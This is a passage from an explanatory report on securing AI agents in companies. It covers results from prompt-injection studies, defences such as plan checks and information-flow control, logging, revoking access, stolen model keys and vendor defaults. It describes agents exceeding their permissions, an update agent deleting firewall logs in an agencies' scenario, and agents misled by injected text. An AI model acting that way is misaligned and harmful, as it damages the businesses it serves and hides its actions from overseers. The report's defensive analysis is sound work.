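| Risky direct web requests | Does an agent bypass the approved connection to the payment service? | Block direct requests in production |
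| Email to addresses the model chooses | Can a ticket make an agent send order data to a stranger? | Fix the recipient or limit the domains |
| Dormant agents and connections | Does last year's returns agent still respond? | Retire what nobody uses |
| Builder credentials | Does a tool use the manager's login? | Use the user's login or a system account |
| Keys in the agent's definition | Did someone leave a payment key there after a test? | Move keys to secure storage |
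| Unreviewed MCP tools | Which agents still have the old parcel tracker? | Remove it, and let IT approve new servers |
| No instructions | Does the records agent have a stated purpose and limits? | Write them, and monitor what the agent does |
| No active owner | Who is responsible for the triage agent? | Assign an owner or retire the agent |

Microsoft counts more than half of these problems in the help-desk agent from its earlier example. Restricting emails to a fixed recipient is a stronger remedy than written instructions, because the restriction holds even if the model is fooled into ignoring its instructions.

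The list's ten checks also apply to one agent at a time, so the triage agent and the finance agent could each pass them all and still form a route from a stranger's ticket to a payment. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) addresses this gap by analysing, before the agents run, how the permissions of a company's different agents combine. Administrators can then find combinations that need a redesign or an approval step.

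### How many attacks the checks stop, and how many tasks

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested agents without enforcement, leaving decisions about privileges to the models. It ran 500 attacks against each of four models in each of two kinds of agent. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded against agents that chose their steps as they went along, and 79.05% against agents that wrote a plan first. More capable models tended to be easier to manipulate because they were better at following complicated instructions.

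Newer models may resist injected instructions better. In a small pilot test in *Least-Privilege Auditing*, a newer agent without any defence read the injected instruction in all 20 runs and never followed it. But even if the true success rate were 13%, all 20 attempts would fail about one time in 16. The two studies also used different attacks, so comparing them does not show how much models have improved.

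*Least-Privilege Auditing* based its main test on records of an older agent, against which 45.7% of attacks had succeeded. The attacks came from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. Checking calls against a plan drawn from the user's objective cut the attacks' success rate by about 93%, and each check took microseconds.

At least 15% of legitimate tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. At that rate, at least 150 of every 1,000 tickets in the shop would fail or go back for wider permissions. Stricter versions, which also checked details of the call, reduced attack success at the harmful step to 4.3% and 2.0% but flagged more legitimate work.

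AgentDojo's own tool filter, a simpler defence in which a model selects the tools a task needs, did almost as well. It cut attack success to 6.5% without losing any completed tasks. The version of the new system that only listed permitted tools was statistically no better at stopping attacks than this filter. A company could therefore start with a short list of tools for each kind of task and add finer checks where a mistake would do serious damage.

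*Bounded Agents* (2026) made a harsher assumption, that the attacker fully controls the model. The researchers inserted the harmful tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result depended on how well the limits on delegation were enforced and hardly at all on the model's judgement. The attack succeeded in 18 of 609 combinations of task and attack (about 3%). Some of the other attacks would have failed even without a defence, because the data they needed was not yet available, so the 3% does not measure the effect of enforcement alone.

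A list of permitted actions can't stop every leak. An agent may need to read a confidential complaint and write to a customer, and the leak occurs when it copies the complaint into the message. Information-flow control addresses this by tracking where data came from and restricting where it may go.

*APPA* (2026) tested such a design on three models and recorded no successful attacks in 720 attempts, while the agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of their tasks. With the restrictions open, the agents completed 90.0% to 92.5% of their tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. Part of the test used a prompt that encouraged the agents to follow instructions in the material they read, so ordinary agents might resist more attacks on their own.

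The gap in completed tasks ranges from about 13 to 28 percentage points. If the gap were the same for the shop's 200 refund tickets a day, staff would have to finish another 27 to 57 by hand. How many tasks an agent completes depends heavily on what it can do after a refusal. In *APPA*'s tests on long office workflows, one agent completed 35.0% of tasks without its plans for recovering from a refusal, and 56.5% without the option to branch off part of the work. When the host refuses a step, it should therefore tell the agent which permitted step it can take instead, such as sending the customer a standard reply that contains no confidential text.

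Given these costs, the shop might restrict information flow only in tasks that combine text from outsiders with confidential data or payments. Sorting tickets into categories hardly needs this restriction.

### Logs that show whose words caused an action

When a refund looks wrong, the name of the agent that paid it explains little. The log also needs the requester, the agent that delegated the work, and the source of the content that influenced it. An entry for the refund in the earlier example might contain:

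| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 60417 |
| Requester | Customer 5521 |
| Agent | Finance agent |
| Delegator | Triage agent |
| Content sources | Ticket 8813, parcel tracker, order database |
| Task's grant | Refund order 1042 up to $38, expires 14:30 |
| Action and result | $38 refunded at 14:12 |

If the shop later learns that an attacker controlled the parcel tracker, it can search for every action that the tracker's results influenced. Without a record of the content sources, it would have to review all refunds from that period.

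The host can keep this field accurate when an agent summarizes text by giving each new text the sources of everything in the input that produced it. In a long conversation, this rule soon becomes too cautious, because every answer inherits the sources of everything the agent has read. Starting each subtask with a fresh conversation keeps the list of sources short enough to be useful.

The NSA recommends logging the exact parameters of each call, the identities involved and, where possible, a cryptographic hash of the result. A hash is a code computed from a text that can later prove whether the text has changed. It takes up little space and reveals no customer data, but an investigator can't reconstruct the text from it.

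Complete logs can become very large, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that much of the logged content is repetitive. In the earlier example of a 20-call run, the model processed 230,000 text tokens, but the starting input and the 19 tool results came to only 21,000. If the host stored each text once and then referred to it, the log would be about a tenth of the size.

The agencies recommend running agents without write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. In their scenario of the update agent that deleted the firewall logs, either measure would have saved the evidence.

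### Revoking access in order

An administrator who discovers an attack may want to disable everything at once. If all the shop's agents share an account, that is the only option, and it stops ticket sorting, record keeping and refunds together. With separate identities, the shop can work from the narrowest measure to the widest:

1. Save the logs, and disconnect the tool or block the input that carries the attack. Other work continues.
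2. Cancel the affected tasks' grants and the links that let the suspect agent delegate. It can then no longer bring other agents into the attack.
3. Revoke the agent's refresh tokens and then its access tokens. In the opposite order, the host could obtain a new access token in between. Some services don't check for revocation and accept an access token until it expires, so the shop may have to block the agent at the service itself.
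4. Disable the agent's identity in the registry, and let staff or a simple program take over its essential work.
5. Replace every key that the agent could have read. If nobody is misusing a key yet, install the new one in the programs that need it before disabling the old one. If someone is, disable it immediately and accept the interruption.
6. Disable shared accounts only if the attack continues, because this affects agents that have done nothing wrong.

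If an attacker is already moving money, the shop should first suspend automatic refunds. Staff can still pay urgent refunds by hand while the triage agent keeps sorting tickets. The agencies call this graceful degradation, which means that a system keeps partly working when one part fails.

To prepare for this, the shop needs a list of which programs use which keys, and at least one employee who can issue refunds without an agent. A rehearsal on a quiet day would show whether disabling the triage agent's identity leaves the other two working, or whether they are connected through a shared key that nobody wrote down.

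## How often does this happen in practice, and who is responsible for the settings?

Nobody has reliable figures for how common these problems are. Thieves have run up large bills with other people's model keys and used stolen integration credentials to copy data from many companies at once. Faulty agents have also overspent without any attacker. Attacks in which one agent misleads another are known mainly from researchers' tests.

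### Stolen and exposed model keys

An attacker who can use a company's model key can spend the company's money without accessing its agents. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024) describes an early case detected by the security company Sysdig. The attackers stole cloud credentials and tried to use them to reach Anthropic's Claude models, planning to eventually sell the access.

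Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes Storm-2139, a network that Microsoft is suing. According to Microsoft, the network's members collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources, used them to enter accounts with AI services, and resold the access. The buyers often wanted to make sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft does not say how much the customers lost.

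Several customers of Google's Gemini models have published their bills. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes the case of Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia. An attacker found the address of a small web application that Davies had published months earlier. No agent was involved, but the application was another confused deputy because it signed every request with Davies's key, which let the attacker spend Davies's money without seeing the key.

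The $7 budget only triggered an alert, which arrived the next morning. The account also had a spending cap of about $1,400, but when spending passed a threshold during the attack, Google automatically raised the cap to at least ten times that amount. Google has reportedly waived the charge.

Other accounts are similar. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports on a software business that feared bankruptcy. TechRadar's *$15k bill destroyed a solo developer's startup* describes a developer who revoked a key within minutes of a billing alert, but the alert was based on old figures. The owner of a family tyre shop wrote on Google's developer forum that a Google Maps key had gained access to Gemini (*Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*). Another user on the forum had created a key during a Google training session and never shared it (*Unexpected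 Gemini API Billing Spike*).

| Victim | Usual spending or budget | Bill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consultant, Australia | $7 budget | $18,400 | Overnight |
| Software business, Mexico | $180 a month | $82,300 | 48 hours |
| Tyre shop, Brazil | $44 a month | $14,000, of which $6,500 was pending | First $7,500 within an hour |
| Solo developer | Not reported | $15,400 | Not reported |
| Company in Japan | Not reported | $128,000 | Not reported |
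| User of a training key | Not reported | $6,900 | About a month |

The last case shows that a rate limit may do little to keep the bill down. The user counted over a billion requests, and Google refused 99% of them with a "too many requests" status code, but the remaining 1% still cost $6,900.

Most of these figures come from the victims, and people are more likely to publicise a shocking bill than a small one. The cases also overlap, so counting articles would count some thefts twice. Both outlets report the $82,314 bill, and both mention what is probably the same $128,000 bill in Japan.

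A company that runs agents is exposed to the same theft, although none of the thieves needed an agent. The theft could also use up the limits that the company's agents share.

### Overspending without an attacker

Khan compiled the best collection of accidents, with 63 confirmed reports of overspending from 2023 to 2026 in the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. The largest loss was about $2,150. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days. In another project, a model that kept notes on an agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

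Khan sorted these reports by cause, together with 47 related entries such as requests for missing budget features. Retry loops were the largest group, at 27 of the 110 entries, and 11 entries involved delegation to several agents. These counts are rough because a second reader agreed only moderately with the sorting, though the two readers agreed much more closely on which entries were confirmed incidents.

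Developers often fixed a reported fault within a day or two. Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, but this is partly a result of the method, since nobody has a reason to complain about an overrun that was prevented.

The accidents cost far less than the thefts, possibly because a faulty agent usually makes one call after another, while a thief can send thousands at once. The two collections are hard to compare, though, because Khan's comes from open-source projects and leaves out closed products and incidents that companies recorded only internally.

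### Stolen credentials that opened other systems

In August 2025, thieves copied data from the Salesforce accounts of companies that had connected Drift, a marketing tool made by Salesloft. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, they had entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stolen the access tokens that linked Drift to its customers' systems.

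Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves went on to export large volumes of records between 8 and 18 August, including support cases and user lists. They then searched the records for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and access tokens for Snowflake, a data platform. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes a Google analyst who knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

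The thefts are good evidence that an attacker who holds a tool's credentials will search whatever the tool can read for more keys, as in the route from the shop's triage agent to the payment key. They are not evidence about prompt injection, because the thieves abused an integration and did not have to mislead a language model.

The thieves also used Drift's access tokens to open email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts in the same company, which supports keeping permissions narrow.

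Vercel (2026), a web-hosting company, traces its April 2026 break-in to Context.ai, a third-party AI tool that one employee used. The attacker compromised the tool, took over the employee's Google account and then their Vercel account, and finally reached internal systems that held customers' settings, which can include keys and passwords. Customers can mark these values as sensitive so that nobody can read them back. The attacker read values that were not marked, and Vercel told the affected customers to replace their credentials immediately. Again, the bulletin describes stolen access and does not mention a misled agent.

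In July 2026, AI agents used harvested credentials to move across a company's internal systems, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, describes the intrusion as an accident by OpenAI.

### Demonstrations and an audit of public code

The attacks on ServiceNow's agents, Vertex AI and Copilot Studio belong in a separate category, because researchers carried them out on systems they had set up or had permission to use. *AI Agents*, the AI Agent Index's entry on ServiceNow's product, lists AppOmni's work under known incidents but labels it risk research. The entry's compilers found no safety evaluations by ServiceNow and no third-party tests.

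A demonstration shows that an attack works under stated settings. Many companies probably use those settings when they are the defaults, but the researchers did not count how many do.

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure the share of public MCP software that limits size, call rate, repeated steps or spending. They collected 4,535 repositories for tool servers and for the code that carries messages between servers and hosts. They picked 100 at random and searched the full code of the 95 that were still public for signs of a limit. Two researchers read every match to check whether it was a working safeguard.

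Seventeen of the 95 repositories (17.9%) had at least one verified safeguard. Nine limited repeated steps, seven limited the rate of calls, five limited the size of inputs and one limited cost. Some had more than one, but none had all four. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between about 12% and 27%.

Such a count can easily mislead if it covers too few files. In an earlier pass, Zhang and colleagues searched only the few files they had first collected from 3,830 repositories and verified a safeguard in 1.9%. That search missed 16 of the 17 repositories where the full audit later found one.

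Even the full audit could not detect limits that companies set only at deployment, such as a spending cap at the model provider. It also covered servers and message-carrying code, whereas Zhang and colleagues argue that the host should enforce these limits. A tool server without a spending limit is not necessarily faulty, because it may not have access to the price of model calls. The audit therefore gives companies a reason not to rely on their tool servers for protection, but it is much weaker evidence of how many companies are unprotected.

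### Why there is no reliable rate

A rate needs a count of incidents and a count of the systems in which they could have happened:

Incident rate = incidents ÷ (systems in use × time)

Both counts are missing. Many incidents never become public, and some victims may never notice them because the agent's answers and logs can look normal.

The number of installations is just as uncertain. If the projects in Khan's catalogue had 10,000 installations in total, 63 incidents would be about one for every 160, and if they had a million, about one for every 16,000. Khan chose many of the projects because users had complained about costs, and says the catalogue shows that overspending recurs but not how common it is.

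As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular agent projects chosen without regard to such complaints and found relevant reports in 12. This makes it less likely that the first search had picked out unusual projects. But the count treats all projects with reports the same, regardless of how many users or complaints each has.

Companies that sell security products publish many of the available percentages, and they benefit if customers are worried. *Sanctioned AI agents, not hackers, leaking credentials between departments* (Gibson, 2026) reports figures from Mimecast, which sells protection for email and workplace chat. In a survey Mimecast cites, more than 70% of IT and security decision-makers expected attacks on platforms such as Slack and Teams to harm their business in 2026. Respondents could say this without ever having had an incident. Mimecast also says that approved agents increasingly expose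 credentials by copying them from one platform to another, which is plausible, but the 70% figure does not measure it.

Business Standard (2026) reports that techniques for gaining access to AI models made up 16% of those the security company CrowdStrike observed in attacks from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. This share can rise even when the number of attacks does not. Suppose CrowdStrike saw 1,000 uses of ATLAS techniques in one year, 160 of them to gain access to models. If the other 840 fell by half the next year and the 160 stayed the same, the share would rise to 28%. CrowdStrike also sees mainly attacks on its own customers and those in the cases it investigates.

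Reports of exposure do not show how often incidents happen either, because a credential can be exposed without being misused. Pogorelec (2026), for example, warns in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* of dormant agents that keep credentials a thief could use.

### "Working as intended"

When researchers reported their findings, several of the responsible companies and developers replied that the software was working as intended. ServiceNow told AppOmni that its agents' behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Google gave Shparaga and Hasson a similar answer about Vertex AI, but also asked its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. Google's guidance now describes alternatives to the default account.

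Zhang and colleagues told the maintainers of the MCP Python SDK, a standard code library for building MCP software, about repeated billing of tool results. The maintainers closed the report, replying that the library does not put results back into the model's input and that the host application is responsible for limiting this. When the paper appeared, Mistral, Groq and the developers of two agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, were still reviewing the reports they had received.

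Vendors have a serious argument for making customers responsible for the settings. Only the customer knows which agents should work together, how large a normal refund is and which employees may see a complaint, and administrators could change every ServiceNow setting that AppOmni used. ServiceNow's agent discovery also lets agents finish requests that none of them could complete alone. A strict default would break some legitimate work, as Microsoft's block on builder credentials does for agents that run in the background.

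Limits on size and spending can also do damage. Khan quotes a maintainer of the agent framework smolagents, who declined to shorten an agent's history automatically because that "would introduce silent errors". An agent that has lost part of a document may give a wrong answer, which is harder to notice than a high bill. A spending cap can also take a growing business offline on its busiest day, which a provider can prevent by raising the cap automatically.

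Researchers and customers answer that people cannot change a setting they do not know about. AppOmni writes that ServiceNow groups agents into teams "often without users realizing it", and that most administrators are unaware of the components that pass work between agents. Clearer documentation helps only those who read it. The vendor can change a default once; otherwise every customer has to find the setting, and the least experienced are the most likely to miss it. Davies, who works with AI professionally, found nine Google Cloud safety features, all off by default, that could have prevented the loss.

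The tyre shop's owner has an even stronger case. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the owner points out that Google's documentation had for years told customers to put Maps keys in public web pages, because such keys were not secret. When the owner later enabled Gemini for a small internal application, every unrestricted key in the project gained access to it, by the owner's account without warning. The owner could have kept the key from accessing Gemini by restricting it to Maps in 2021. But Google's service turned a key that was safe to publish into a dangerous one, and the owner had no obvious reason to check it again.

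Google's position on such bills is less clear, but the user of the training key quotes a support employee as saying that any usage not caused by Google's own error counts as "valid usage", even if the customer did not intend it. In Google's favour, a provider often cannot tell a thief's request from a customer's when both carry a valid key, and answering either one uses computing power. But a provider can see when an account that normally spends $44 a month has just spent $7,500 in an hour, and it is in a better position to pause that account than a customer whose billing data arrives late.

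Providers and security companies both have a financial interest here. Providers earn money from use, and cautious default settings can lead to more support calls and fewer sales. AppOmni and XM Cyber, where Shparaga and Hasson work, sell security products for the kinds of risk they describe.

Both sides agree that limits on the repeated billing of tool results belong in the host, so they disagree less than the closed report suggests. When a company builds its own system, the host is the company's own code, and the company has to implement the limits. In Now Assist or Copilot Studio, the vendor runs the host and customers can use only the controls it provides, so the maintainers' argument makes the vendor responsible.

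A reasonable division of responsibility would follow from what each side can know. Vendors should choose narrow defaults for anything that widens access without the customer deciding, such as automatic teams of agents, project-wide accounts and old keys that gain new powers. Customers should set the limits that depend on their business, such as the largest refund an agent may pay. Vercel moved in this direction after its break-in by announcing stronger defaults for the values its customers store.

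### What official guidance asks of vendors and operators

Cyber agencies took a position on default settings before AI agents became common. *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, its American counterpart CISA and agencies from other countries, asks providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of the users who depend on them. It also calls for products that need configuration to be secure against common threats by default. By that standard, ServiceNow's reply that customers can change the settings is incomplete.

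The newer guidance on agents leaves operators with most of the daily work, such as keeping the registry and logs that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. But the agencies also say designers should help decide which actions need a person's approval, so the vendor of a finished platform shares that task. Only MCP's designers can address some of the NSA's criticisms of the protocol, such as its failure to require access tokens to expire.

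OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption recommends limits on input size, rate limits, timeouts and monitoring. Whoever builds or runs the application, which may be a vendor or the company itself, is responsible for these. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more general. It asks each organisation to document who is responsible for managing AI risks and to have policies for risks from outside suppliers. The online shop would have to name an employee to check the parcel tracker's access, but the framework does not specify whether the shop or the tracker's vendor should have restricted that access.

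NIST's framework is voluntary, and OWASP's list has no legal force of its own. Neither determines who pays after a theft, so a victim may depend on the contract or on the provider's goodwill, as Davies did.

Operators also have to do much of the clean-up when a vendor loses their credentials. After the Drift thefts, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the stolen access tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft. Larsen and colleagues still advised Drift's customers to review every application they had connected to it, replace the credentials, and search their own Salesforce records for passwords and keys that the thieves might have found. The amount of work depended partly on what employees had written in support cases over the years, which no vendor's default settings could have controlled.
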